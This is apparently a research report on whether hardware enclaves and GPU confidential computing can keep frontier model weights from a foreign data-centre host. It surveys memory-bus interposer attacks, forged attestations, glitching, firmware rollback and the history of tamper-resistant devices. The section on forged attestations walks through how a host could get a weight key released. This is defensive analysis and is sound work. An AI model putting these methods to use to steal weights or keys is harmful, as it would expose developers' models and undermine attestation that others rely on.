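*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), which appeared at USENIX Security in 2020, targeted early SGX. That version encrypted memory contents more strongly than today's servers do, but anyone listening on the bus could still see which addresses a program used. In one test, according to *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021), the researchers recovered the English words a user looked up in a protected dictionary program. Addresses alone would reveal much less about a model's weights, because a model reads its weights in much the same order whatever their values. A listener might learn the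 architecture, or which experts a mixture-of-experts model used.

In voltage glitching, an attacker disturbs a chip's power supply at a precise moment so that the chip makes a mistake, such as skipping a security check. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers used glitches to get past the signature check on the AMD Secure Processor and load their own firmware. The Secure Processor generates the memory keys and signs the attestations, so control of it undermines nearly all of SEV-SNP's guarantees. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reports that people have used the same kind of attack on the AMD-based computers in Tesla cars to switch on paid features for free. A car owner who does this is in much the same position as a foreign host, since both possess a machine holding secrets that its supplier wants to keep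 from them.

AMD excludes glitching from its guarantees, but it sometimes issues fixes for excluded attacks. In December 2025 it released firmware updates for another physical attack, which could let an attacker run code on the Secure Processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the updates as extra protection against an attack outside the threat model.

BadRAM used a memory module that misreported its size, which created duplicate addresses through which an attacker could reach protected data. Intel and AMD responded by adding start-up checks, but within a year the same team got past them with Battering RAM, which uses an interposer that behaves normally during start-up and creates the duplicate addresses afterwards. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, explains that an attacker can then replay or inject encrypted data to read and change the memory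 of an SGX program at will. The researchers also reported getting past attestation on updated AMD servers. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of this work took place, concluded that the software fixes had left the underlying hardware exposed.

WireTap reads memory traffic without altering it. The researchers used it to extract the key an SGX machine uses to sign its attestations, in about 45 minutes according to Particle News' *wiretap attack steals intel sgx attestation keys via ddr4 interposer*. Intel described WireTap and Battering RAM as specific to its third-generation Xeon servers, which use DDR4. Newer servers use DDR5, which is faster and harder to intercept, so for a few weeks a developer could reasonably have thought they were safe from hobbyists.

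### TEE.fail and the keys of updated servers

The WireTap researchers then extended their method to DDR5. Chuang, Seto and colleagues summarised the results in a conference poster, *TEE.fail: Breaking Trusted Execution Environments via Memory Bus Interposition*, and presented the full paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. They built their equipment from second-hand parts, including an outdated signal analyser not designed for this purpose. They estimate that a computer hobbyist could do the same for under $1,000.

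The attack needs control of the operating system as well as physical access. Intel's protection requires a server with at least 16 memory channels, but the team's equipment could monitor only one, so the researchers used the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel and to control when the protected program ran. A host already has both kinds of access, which a burglar would struggle to get.

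The team targeted the calculation that produces a digital signature. In ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, the signer chooses a new secret number *k* for each signature and publishes two numbers, *r* and *s*, that satisfy

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*,

where *h* is the hash of the message, *d* is the secret signing key and *n* is a fixed public number. An outsider who knows the message is missing only *k* and *d*. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can therefore calculate the signing key:

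*d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *h*) mod *n*.

The program uses *k* a few bits at a time, selecting one value from a small table for each group of bits. The table's values are public, and deterministic encryption gives each a recognisable ciphertext. The team recorded these ciphertexts and watched which one the program selected at each step, which let them reconstruct *k* from a single signature.

The key they extracted ranks one level above the attestation key. Intel issues a certificate for it, and each processor uses it to certify the attestation keys of both SGX and TDX. Anyone who has it can use any computer to create new attestation keys and sign any report. The researchers took it from machines that Intel's service rated "UpToDate", the best status, so installing every firmware update would not have prevented the attack. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless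 TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the attack takes about 15 minutes, and the team forged an attestation with nonsensical measurements that still verified as UpToDate.

The result on AMD was narrower. The team attacked a Zen 5 server with ciphertext hiding, which stops a hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but does not stop someone listening on the bus. They recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. OpenSSL's code was "constant-time", meaning it was written so that its timing reveals nothing about the key. These keys belonged to the software in the virtual machine. The poster does not report the theft of AMD's own attestation key, so TEE.fail gives a host less power to forge attestations on AMD servers than on Intel ones.

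The researchers then used the stolen Intel key to forge a CPU attestation for dstack, a toolkit for running applications under TDX. They paired it with a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a GPU in a different computer, which they presented as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed the checks for NVIDIA's confidential computing, although they ran without any TEE protection and did not use the attested GPU.

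Intel's notice also lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption with a microcode update (a patch to the processor's internal instructions). A developer with these servers abroad will therefore have the problem until it replaces them.

### DDRop and the memory of a running machine

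Unlike TEE.fail, which reads encrypted traffic, the attack in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) changes what the memory stores. A small board drops selected writes to memory without the processor detecting it. The old data stay in place, and the processor accepts them as current because server memory has no freshness protection. The researchers claim this is the first active interposer attack to work on DDR5, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

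On Intel servers, the team used the missing writes to corrupt the TDX module's private address tables. A virtual machine the attacker controlled could then reach any physical address in memory, including those holding other virtual machines' security settings.

In one demonstration, the researchers switched a victim machine into debug mode. They did not have the key that encrypts its settings, so their changes produced random values, and each attempt had a 50% chance of turning debugging on. Once it was on, the hypervisor could copy the victim's memory in readable form. They then restored the original settings, and the victim kept running with its attestation status unchanged. A developer's policy may require debugging to be off, as the earlier example did, but that check happens before the key to the weights is released and would not detect a later change.

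In another demonstration, the researchers started a virtual machine with software they chose and replaced its launch measurement with that of a trusted machine. The processor then signed a report containing the false measurement. Intel's stronger memory setting, cryptographic integrity mode, blocks the debug attack but not this one, because the attacker alters only their own virtual machine.

DDRop has a more limited effect on AMD servers, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Intel and AMD told the researchers that the attack falls outside their threat models because it needs physical access.

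DDRop requires one visit to the server, lasting a few minutes, and the attacker does the rest through software. Unlike TEE.fail's device, DDRop's does not slow the memory down, which makes it harder to notice. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a dishonest technician, tamper with a server during delivery, or rely on a government to compel access.

### How a forged attestation passes the key-release service

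Suppose a developer applies its release policy to Intel servers in a foreign data centre. The host has the encrypted weights on its disks and wants the weight key. With a stolen Intel key, as in TEE.fail, it can use an ordinary computer with no TEE to request the weight key. With an altered measurement, as in DDRop, it can send the request from a confidential virtual machine that runs the host's own software. The table shows how both requests go through the developer's checks.

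| Check | Stolen Intel key | Altered measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Is the CPU genuine and on the developer's list? | Passes if the key came from a listed server | Passes, because a listed CPU signs the report |
| Is the CPU's firmware current? | Passes, because the host writes the answer | Passes, because the firmware really is current |
| Is the software the approved image? | Passes, because the host copies the approved measurement | Passes, because the host has replaced the real measurement |
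| Is debugging off? | Passes, because the host writes the answer | Passes, because debugging really is off |
| Is the GPU genuine and in confidential mode? | Passes with a report from a real GPU elsewhere | Passes with a real GPU, attached or elsewhere |
| Does the evidence contain the new nonce? | Passes, because the host includes it before signing | Passes, because the host's software includes it |

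A host with a stolen key can defeat the first check, because the service accepts the signature as proof that an Intel processor wrote the report. The report's other details about the CPU are then only the host's claims. If the host instead alters the measurement, the signature is genuine but the software check passes when it should fail. TDX also has registers for measurements of software that loads after launch, but these may not help, because a malicious program that starts first can report whatever later measurements the developer expects.

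The host can easily learn the approved measurement, because it appears in every honest attestation from the same image. It can just as easily supply the GPU report by passing the verifier's nonce to a GPU anywhere. The shared nonce proves that both reports are new, but not that the two chips are in the same machine.

The service now encrypts the weight key with the public key in the forged report. Since the host made that key pair, it can recover the weight key and decrypt the terabyte of weights on its disks. Asad and Grunseid note that the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates, but this doesn't protect the weights, because a thief who already has the weight key can run the model on any suitable hardware without confidential mode.

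The theft would look like an ordinary restart in the developer's log. If the developer kept its key service offline between planned restarts, a request at an odd hour would fail, so the host would have to wait for a planned restart or cause a power cut. A list of approved chips would stop a forger who had extracted a key from a second-hand server. It would do much less against the host, which can extract a key from one of the approved servers in its own racks.

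Nobody has publicly carried out this whole sequence against an AI developer's key service, but TEE.fail demonstrated the hardest parts on Intel hardware, and the remaining steps follow the normal release procedure. This looks like the more dangerous of the two routes, because the host only has to break one CPU once and never has to access the weights while they are protected.

A host may also be able to pass off another machine's CPU attestation as its own without stealing a key. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the standard protocol for secure connections. An attacker could let a client verify a legitimate server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation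 to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. A developer that releases keys over attested TLS should check whether its version has the same weakness.

### Recovering the key or the weights directly

A host that attacks the running machine would do best to look for the weight key, which is much smaller than the weights and decrypts all of them. Chuang and colleagues carried out a closely similar attack on Secret, a blockchain network that relies on SGX and keeps its users' data private with one master key shared among its machines. They ignored the attestation system and used their interposer to extract a private key from one machine's protected program. They then used that key to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data.

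The single-use private key that protects the weight key in transit to the virtual machine could be a similar target. The host can keep a copy of the encrypted message and could decrypt it if it extracted the private key from memory traffic. TEE.fail recovered a signing key from a single operation, so using the private key only once may not protect it. Whether the attack would work depends on how the encryption library handles the key, and the researchers did not test this case. This possible attack matters particularly for AMD servers, where they recovered software keys but not the attestation key.

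DDRop offers a more direct method on Intel servers in the default memory mode. A host that copied the virtual machine's memory while the model was loading could find the weight key and some of the weights in readable form. A careful developer would erase both from main memory once the weights were on the GPU. Even then, the virtual machine keeps control of the GPU, including, as Gu and colleagues point out, the full privileges needed to configure it. Since Intel's debug functions allow writing as well as reading, a host that had turned on debugging might be able to make the virtual machine copy the weights back out. Nobody has demonstrated this attack, which would take considerable work but would not require opening the GPU.

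HyperTheft, an attack published in 2024, extracts a neural network's weights from ciphertext side channels, the patterns that appear in encrypted memory when a program writes related values to the same addresses. It does not need the encryption key, so encrypted weights can leak even if the key stays secret. The risk is greater for a developer that runs a small model on a CPU, because the calculations keep changing the contents of main memory. A frontier model does nearly all its calculations on GPUs. Its weights pass through the CPU's memory when the server loads them, but most of the intermediate results never appear there, so someone monitoring the CPU's memory bus would miss most of the patterns that such an attack needs. HyperTheft is therefore weak evidence that a host could recover a trillion parameters from a GPU server.

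### The memory inside the GPU package

No researchers appear to have publicly reported reading a model's weights from the on-package memory of a data-centre GPU. The earlier GPU attacks that Gu and colleagues list use electromagnetic signals, shared caches, weak separation between users of one GPU, and injected code.

The lack of a published attack is some evidence that it is difficult to get inside the package without destroying the chip. But academic researchers also have good reasons not to try. Data-centre GPUs are expensive to break for practice, and they can defeat the system through the CPU for less than $1,000. A state laboratory could afford to ruin dozens of GPUs, and would be unlikely to publish its results.

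Memory interposer attacks have proved much less expensive than earlier estimates suggested. Chuang and colleagues note that defenders of TEE-based services had argued that such attacks needed expensive equipment and carefully controlled laboratories, and that earlier work put the cost of a set-up at around $170,000. The team's own equipment cost less than a hundredth of that. DDRop, a year later, cost $159 in parts, excluding assembly and months of research. GPU memory is harder to attack than a memory module in a socket, so the cost may not fall in the same way, but developers should not assume that the current lack of published attacks on GPU memory will last.

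One recent attack shows that owners can also tamper with NVIDIA's data-centre chips. TechRadar reports that a researcher who writes as Kate used voltage glitching on the GA100, the chip in NVIDIA's A100. She worked on a cheaper card that contains the same chip with most of its memory switched off, and restored the full 80 gigabytes by altering settings that NVIDIA meant to lock permanently at the factory. She said OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had designed the glitching board, which suggests that such attacks may soon require less expertise. She did not report taking any weights or attestation keys, and the GA100 predates NVIDIA's confidential mode. The result is still relevant to the newer Hopper and Blackwell chips because NVIDIA also burns each GPU's identity key into the chip, and nobody outside the company can say how well these chips resist glitching.

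If someone learns to read the memory stacks, how useful the data is will depend on whether the GPU encrypts it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, does, which would leave the attacker with ciphertext. It did not test this claim, which contradicts Jain and colleagues' account, and it notes that no cloud company yet offered B100s in confidential mode. A developer planning to put weights on Blackwell GPUs abroad should ask NVIDIA to confirm in writing whether the GPU encrypts this memory and, if so, whether the encryption is deterministic.

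## How long has tamper-resistant hardware held out against its owners?

For more than thirty years, manufacturers have sold hardware designed to keep secrets from its buyers, and attackers have broken most of the well-known examples. The owner of a pay-television card or a games console can work on the device unsupervised, as a foreign host can with the servers in its data centre.

The dates in the third column are those on which a break became public, which may be well after somebody first managed it.

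| Device | On sale from | Broken | What the attacker needed | Did one break open every unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-TV smart cards | Around 1990 | Repeatedly by 1996 | From adhesive tape to a rented chip-editing machine | Only where cards shared keys |
| DS5002FP security chip | Early 1990s | 1996 | A student laboratory, under three months, about $300 | No, each chip had its own key |
| IBM 4758 cryptographic module | Late 1990s | 2001, through its software | An insider with 20 minutes' access and a $995 circuit board | No |
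| First Xbox | 2001 | 2002 | Three weeks of spare time, about $50 a board | Yes |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | By 2011 | A small added circuit | No, owners had to modify each console |
| TPM, a PC security chip | Mid-2000s | 2010 | About six months and a chip-editing machine | No |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 2010 | A small group and a mistake by Sony | Yes |
| Two PIN terminals | By 2007 | 2008 | A paperclip or a needle, and a recorder | No, a thief had to tap each one |
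| Xbox One | 2013 | 2026 | One expert, custom equipment, up to millions of restarts | No, and it affects only early consoles |
| Nintendo Switch | 2017 | 2018 | A computer and a cable | Yes, every console sold by then |

### Cards and chips in private hands

Some of the first pay-TV cards came with every channel switched on, and the broadcaster sent a signal to turn off the channels a viewer had not paid for. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) describes how viewers stopped the card from recording the change by putting tape over one of its contacts. *Low Cost Attacks on Tamper Resistant Devices* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1997) mentions a later trick, in which hackers replaced a chip in the decoder with one that blocked the message cancelling a subscription. Both tricks worked because the device kept running until it received an order to stop, and its owner controlled whether the order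 arrived. A foreign host has the same control over a server's network connection.

Attackers also opened up the chips themselves. Anderson and Kuhn exposed a working smart card processor with about $30 of supplies from a pharmacy. Some pay-TV pirates used a focused ion beam, which can cut and redraw a chip's wiring. The machine cost several million dollars, but they could rent time on one. Kömmerling and Kuhn report in *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* that attackers had already used many such methods against widely deployed systems.

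The DS5002FP, a chip made by Dallas Semiconductor for payment terminals and pay-TV, worked much like a modern confidential server. It kept its program and data encrypted in an external memory chip, used the memory address as part of the encryption, and could erase its key if an alarm went off. A European signals security agency had described this series of chips as the most secure on general sale. Kuhn broke it without opening the chip or finding a weakness in the cipher.

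He exploited the chip's practice of encrypting one byte at a time. His equipment replaced an encrypted instruction with a guess, monitored what the processor did and then reset the processor, more than 300 times a second. Two bytes have 65,536 possible values, so he could try them all in under four minutes. This taught him how to encrypt his own instructions, which he used to make the chip output its whole memory.

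Today's servers encrypt 16 bytes at a time, which leaves far too many values to try. But DDRop showed that an attacker can also make these servers act on the wrong data from their memory.

### Games consoles

Microsoft hid a decryption key for the first Xbox inside one of the console's chips. *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (Huang, 2002) explains that the chip sent the key and the start-up code to the main processor unencrypted, over a connection that the designers assumed was too fast to tap. Huang, then at MIT, considered opening the chip but judged this too difficult and expensive. The memory bus had too many wires to tap, but the connection between two support chips needed only ten signals, so he built a small board to record them.

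A commercial analyser for this connection cost over $25,000. Huang's boards cost about $50 each, and designing and making them took three weeks of his spare time, including five days at the factory. Every Xbox contained the same key, so the one he extracted worked for all of them. Another hacker then bypassed the protection without the key by changing unencrypted start-up settings.

Nobody had to extract a key from a chip to break the PlayStation 3. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow showed that Sony had reused the secret number *k* when signing software with ECDSA, the scheme that TEE.fail later attacked. If two signatures use the same *k*, then

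*k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂)(*s*₁ − *s*₂)⁻¹ mod *n*,

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the hashes of the two messages and *s*₁ and *s*₂ come from the signatures. Anyone who knows *k* can calculate Sony's signing key, which every PlayStation 3 trusted. A similar mistake at Intel, AMD or NVIDIA could undermine a whole generation of servers without the host touching one.

Researchers published a flaw in the permanent start-up code of the Nintendo Switch's NVIDIA processor 13 months after the console went on sale. Nintendo could not correct the code in consoles it had already sold. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs also start from permanent code, so a flaw in that code could last as long as the hardware.

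The Xbox One was a notable exception, with no major hack until March 2026. Microsoft had learned from its earlier consoles, and its engineer Tony Chen explained the improvements in a 2019 talk cited by Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived Xbox One Receives Its First Major Hack* (2026). According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, a separate security processor started first and ran only about 19 kilobytes of permanent code. Microsoft had reviewed this code extensively, disabled the debugging connections and added random delays to make precisely timed attacks harder.

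Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher, defeated these measures with two voltage glitches during start-up. The first stopped the processor from switching on its memory protection, and the second made it run data that he had supplied. Each worked about 1% of the time, so both worked together in about

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of attempts, or one in 10,000. That would be hopeless for someone with a single chance. An owner can automate the restarts, and at one restart a second (an invented figure) 10,000 attempts would take less than three hours. Finding the right timing took far longer, with up to millions of attempts.

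The attack gives full control of the console and can decrypt its games and firmware. In *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, Schneier (2026) relays Gaasedelen's view that Microsoft cannot patch the flaw because it is in the silicon. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* notes that the attack works only on the original version of the console.

### Hardware that erases its secrets

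Consoles and pay-TV cards are mostly designed to keep the owner out, while banks have long used equipment that also reacts when somebody gets in. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson) distinguishes three kinds of protection. Tamper-evident seals show afterwards that someone has opened a device. Tamper-resistant barriers, such as locks or hard resin, slow the attacker down. Tamper-responsive devices use sensors to detect an intrusion and then erase their secrets.

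The early bank security modules were metal boxes with a switch that cut the power to the memory that held the keys when someone lifted the lid. A service engineer could disable the switch on one visit and take the keys on the next. Attackers could also drill through the lid, so manufacturers added light sensors. They later set the electronics in resin, but an attacker with a few minutes alone could scrape it away with a knife.

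Erasing the keys turned out to be hard as well. Anderson and Kuhn examined a bank's module from the late 1980s and found that its memory still held 90% to 95% of the master key bits correctly after losing power, because the chips had stored the same values for years. Suppose ten bits of a two-part key were wrong. Searching blindly for them would take about 10¹⁵ operations. But each byte of the key included a check bit, which revealed the bytes that contained a single error. Each of those bytes had seven possible corrections, so the search shrank to about

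3 × 7¹⁰ ≈ 850 million operations,

which an ordinary computer could manage.

IBM designed the 4758, a card costing about $4,000, to resist such attacks. A sheet with four overlapping conductive patterns surrounds the electronics. The card erases its keys if a pattern is broken, or if it detects X-rays or an attempt to chill its memory. It also moves stored values around so that they do not leave a permanent trace. A battery keeps the sensors working when the computer is off, since an attacker could otherwise disable them by unplugging the card.

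### What a certificate covers

The 4758 was the first device to reach the top level of FIPS 140-1, the American government's standard for cryptographic hardware. *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith, Perez and colleagues, 1999) describes the four levels from the IBM team's point of view. Level 1 requires no physical security, Level 2 requires a basic amount, and Level 3 was meant to require a substantial amount. At Level 4, the device must withstand every physical attack that an independent laboratory tries, and the manufacturer must prove mathematically that a formal model of the software is secure. Under the next edition, FIPS 140-2, Level 2 requires evidence of tampering, Level 3 requires erasure when someone opens a cover, and Level 4 requires detection of intrusion from any direction.

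Level 4 still depends on what the laboratory can do. Every material has tiny gaps, so IBM had to agree with the laboratory and the government on the largest hole the sensors could miss, given the drilling technology of the time. A state may have better or newer tools than the laboratory did.

No one was known to have broken the IBM 4758's physical protection by November 2001, according to the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*. But that month two Cambridge researchers, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, described how they had extracted keys through the banking software IBM supplied with it. The device's security certificate covered the hardware and firmware at Level 4 and the operating system at Level 3. It did not cover the banking software, according to the university's page.

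That software let one corrupt employee with 20 minutes' access create thousands of related keys. Finding any one of them revealed the rest. Clayton and Bond report in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* that their $995 board would have needed 69 years to try every possible key. By searching for 16,384 related keys at once, they cut the average time to find one to about 37 hours. The full attack took two such searches. IBM released a fix in February 2002.

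Certified PIN terminals fell to simpler attacks. Drimer and colleagues bought two models, both widely used in British shops, for under $20 each. Both had passed a Visa evaluation. One way to pass was to show that planting a PIN-stealing device would cost more than $25,000 per terminal. The researchers intercepted PINs with a bent paperclip on one model and a needle on the other, which worked because the PIN passed unencrypted between the bank card and the terminal. They then repeated the paperclip attack on a London shop's terminal for BBC television.

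The terminals protected the banks' own keys fairly well but left cardholders' PINs exposed. Merchants bought the terminals from a list the banks had approved, and cardholders had no say. An AI developer should avoid the cardholders' position, where others decide which secrets are worth protecting.

### Why some devices lasted longer

The 4758 and the Xbox One resisted physical attack longer than most devices, and both relied on a small amount of carefully checked code that started before everything else. The 4758 could also respond to an intrusion. The attackers who got past it used the large set of commands that IBM's banking software had added. The inference software on an AI server is much larger than that banking software.

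A compromised device also does less harm if it shares few secrets with other devices. Anderson and Kuhn advise designing a system so that losing a moderate number of devices is not disastrous. A bank can replace a compromised module, change its keys and reissue the affected cards. A developer can likewise give each server its own key for encrypting the weights, but the weights themselves are the same on every server, so a theft from one exposes the model on all of them, much as the key extracted from one Xbox worked on every other Xbox.

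The closest parallel to a frontier model in a foreign data centre may be the nuclear weapons that the United States kept in allied countries. In the early 1960s it had about 7,000 of them there, from Turkey to Germany. American forces had only token control over some, and officials feared that an ally might seize them in a crisis. President Kennedy ordered the weapons to be brought under firm control or removed.

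Anderson and Kuhn used public sources to piece together how nuclear weapons were protected from tampering. The weapons needed secret codes to arm, and mechanisms inside them could ruin the bomb if someone tried to force it. The designers assumed that a hostile government would sacrifice several bombs to get one that worked. Tests on a related control device showed that chip fragments one millimetre across survived its self-destruction, so programmers split each key into two parts and stored them more than a millimetre apart. Even with these protections, the weapons had armed guards and surprise inspections.

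A senior official at a military agency told Anderson and Kuhn that nobody could keep a chip's contents from a capable and motivated opponent, and that protection could only make an attack slower and more expensive. Banks would never have paid for the protection that nuclear weapons had. A frontier developer might pay for more than a bank would, but it cannot bury a working GPU in concrete, as engineers did with the seismic sensors that monitored nuclear test bans.

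### What the record leaves out

Famous breaks are a poor sample because researchers seldom publish papers about devices they failed to break, so the table probably makes tamper resistance look worse than it is. Some devices survive because few people want to break them. The first Xbox used one security system against copied games, amateur software and Linux, and XboxDevWiki's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* argues that this united three groups of attackers who otherwise had little in common. Microsoft later gave Xbox One owners an official way to run their own programs, which removed one motive for attacking the console and may partly explain why it held out for 12 years.

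Secret breaks also distort the record, by making hardware look more secure than it was. Anderson and Kuhn were not allowed to name the bank whose module had kept its keys, and they thought it unwise to name the manufacturer. They had also heard from a reliable source that an American company had quietly reverse-engineered the Clipper chip, a government encryption device, soon after its launch. A state that broke a device would probably keep quiet too, so the lack of a known break is weaker evidence of security when the likely attacker is an intelligence agency than when it is a hobbyist who wants to publicise the result.

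### Does an AI server resemble a games console?

A foreign state would be a much stronger attacker than almost anyone in the table. Students and amateurs managed several of the breaks listed there with the resources of what IBM called clever outsiders, the first of its three classes of attacker. The second is knowledgeable insiders and the third is funded organisations, which is where a state belongs. A state can own the machines that pay-TV pirates had to rent, and it can hire chip designers.

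It also needs only one success. Suppose an attack on a GPU works 1% of the time and destroys the chip whenever it fails. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

1 − 0.99ᴺ.

If an attack on each GPU has a 1% chance of success, a host that attacks all 72 GPUs in a single rack has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. With 300 GPUs, the chance is 95%. The 1% is hypothetical, and one GPU may hold only part of a model, but the calculation still shows why destroying the chip is a weak deterrent against a host with thousands of them. The developer would notice 300 missing GPUs, but perhaps not before the host had the weights it wanted.

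Unlike Microsoft, which could not watch a console in someone's bedroom, a developer can monitor its servers and refuse them the weight key. The prospect of monitoring changed the attack on the 4758. The original plan needed three sessions with the module, with a week to a month of computing between them. Clayton and Bond concluded that a bank's monitoring might catch the thief in the meantime, so they redesigned the attack to fit into one session. But the bank controlled its own building and records, whereas a developer abroad may have to rely on the host for much of what it sees. The threat of being cut off afterwards would also do little to deter a host that can copy the weights in one visit.

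The developer's best advantage is probably that model weights lose value quickly. The Xbox key was useful for as long as people played on the console, but a frontier model is usually behind its successors within a year or two. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains very little by stealing the old one. Hardware that held out as long as the Xbox One would therefore be more than good enough, but not hardware that failed as quickly as the first Xbox. The confidential mode on NVIDIA's GPUs has been publicly available for much less time than the Xbox One had been when it was broken, and far fewer people have had GPUs that support it at home to experiment on.

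## Can the host withhold patches or return to older firmware?

Without opening the machine, a host can leave a firmware fix uninstalled and, on some servers, return to an old version with known flaws. An attestation includes the firmware version, so the developer can defend against this by having the key-release service refuse out-of-date servers. In May 2026, two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported that this defence fails on AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, because the host can forge the version.

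### Who installs a fix

The firmware that starts an AMD server is stored in a flash memory chip on the motherboard. When AMD fixes a flaw, it sends new firmware to the server makers, which build it into an update for each of their models. The host then installs the update and restarts the machine, though AMD also lets the host load some fixes while the server is running. The developer's virtual machine runs on top of this firmware and cannot replace it. The researchers Shen and Qin point out that anyone who controls the host can rewrite the flash chip through the server's management controller, loading either AMD's latest firmware or a version from years ago.

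Suppose that version 5 of some firmware has a serious flaw and version 6 fixes it.

| What the host does | Version running | Version in the attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Declines the update | 5 | 5 |
| Installs the update, then rolls back | 5 | 5 |
| Misreports the version | 5 | 6 |

A host that withholds a patch or returns to older firmware still sends a true version number, so the developer can refuse to release the key. The developer cannot tell from the number why the firmware is out of date, since the server maker may not have released its update yet. A false version number is much more dangerous, because the developer would release the key to a machine it meant to refuse.

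### Tying the signature to the version

In AMD's first version of SEV, each chip signed all its reports with the same key, and the firmware version was just a number in the report. Shen and Qin cite earlier work in which attackers installed old firmware, used its flaws to extract the key, and then signed reports listing any firmware version they chose.

A chip can block old firmware with fuses, tiny links that it can burn but never restore. If it burns another fuse whenever the security version number rises, its start-up code can count the burned fuses and reject firmware with a lower number. Milan has no rollback protection for its bootloader, the first firmware it loads from flash, so a host can always start an old one. AMD's attestations do include a "committed" version, which Asad and colleagues describe as the lowest version to which the platform can be rolled back. Even where this limit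 works, the host can still choose among the versions above it.

With SEV-SNP, AMD made the signing key itself depend on the version. Each chip has a 256-bit secret, the root seed, in its fuses. In simplified form, the start-up code treats the root seed as *S*₂₅₅ and calculates a seed for each lower version by hashing the one above:

*S*ᵢ₋₁ = H(*S*ᵢ).

Firmware with version number 6 receives *S*₆, and version 5 receives *S*₅. Version 6 can calculate *S*₅ by hashing *S*₆ once, but version 5 would have to reverse the hash to find *S*₆, which nobody knows how to do. An attacker who takes control of version 5 can therefore steal its seed but not the seed of any later version. Milan repeats this process for the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the CPU's microcode, so the signing key depends on all three version numbers.

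The verifier asks AMD for a certificate that matches both the chip and the firmware version in the report. If a host runs version 5 but writes "6" in the report, the signature does not match the certificate. If a serious flaw lets the host steal the version 5 key, the developer can recover by requiring a signature that only version 6 can produce.

A patched server may briefly look unpatched. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD needs some time after an update to issue new certificates, and until then a server can run the new firmware but sign with the old version's key. A server can also look patched when a particular fix is inactive, because newer firmware does not always activate every fix. The latest AMD reports therefore include flags showing which fixes were active when the virtual machine started and which were active when the report was generated. A careful policy would cover the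 flags as well as the version.

### Intel's statuses and NVIDIA's manifests

When Intel fixes a flaw, it raises the security version number, provides new certificates for updated machines and publishes a new list of the versions it considers current. Intel calls this process TCB recovery. Intel's keys also depend on the version, so old firmware should not be able to sign as new firmware. A verifier compares each machine with the list and gives it a status such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate". A server's status can therefore change when Intel updates the list, even if the server itself has not changed.

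"UpToDate" means only that the machine has the fixes on Intel's list, and the servers that TEE.fail broke had this status.

NVIDIA issues its reference values for GPU firmware and drivers as signed manifests, one for each version. A GPU with old firmware still matches the manifest for that version, so a match shows that the firmware is genuine but not that it is current. The developer therefore also has to set a minimum version. NVIDIA can help by revoking the certificate behind an old manifest, and a verifier that checks for revocations will then reject that version. The driver is less of a worry than the firmware, because it is part of the developer's own image, while the host controls the firmware stored on the GPU board.

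### Flaws that a host can exploit through software

Several recent flaws allowed a host to break into confidential virtual machines on AMD servers without physical access. Researchers presented one of them, CacheWarp, at a conference in 2024. It let an attacker who controlled the hypervisor use a faulty processor instruction to return parts of a virtual machine's memory to an earlier state. AMD fixed the flaw in its Milan processors with a microcode update, and the next generation, Genoa, did not have it.

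The table lists four later flaws. Naples, Rome, Milan, Genoa and Turin are successive generations of AMD's EPYC server processors.

| Flaw | Main server chips affected | Access needed | Fix sent to server makers | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcode signature flaw (CVE-2024-56161) | Naples to Turin | Administrator on the host | December 2024, with Turin's due in April 2025 | February 2025 |
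| StackWarp | Milan, Genoa, Turin | Control of the hypervisor | From mid-2025 | January 2026 |
| Fabricked | Milan, Genoa, Turin | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware | November to December 2025 | April 2026 |
| BREAKFAST | Genoa, Turin | Control of the hypervisor | November to December 2025 | By May 2026 |

The microcode flaw was in the processor's check of AMD's signature, so an administrator could load microcode that AMD had never approved. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025), Google researchers reported it on 25 September 2024 and AMD fixed it about 12 weeks later. The fix for Turin processors took longer. AMD added them to the list of affected chips on 7 April 2025, nine weeks after publication, and gave that month as the target for a fix. In the meantime, a developer with weights on Turin servers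 could not demand a patched version because none existed.

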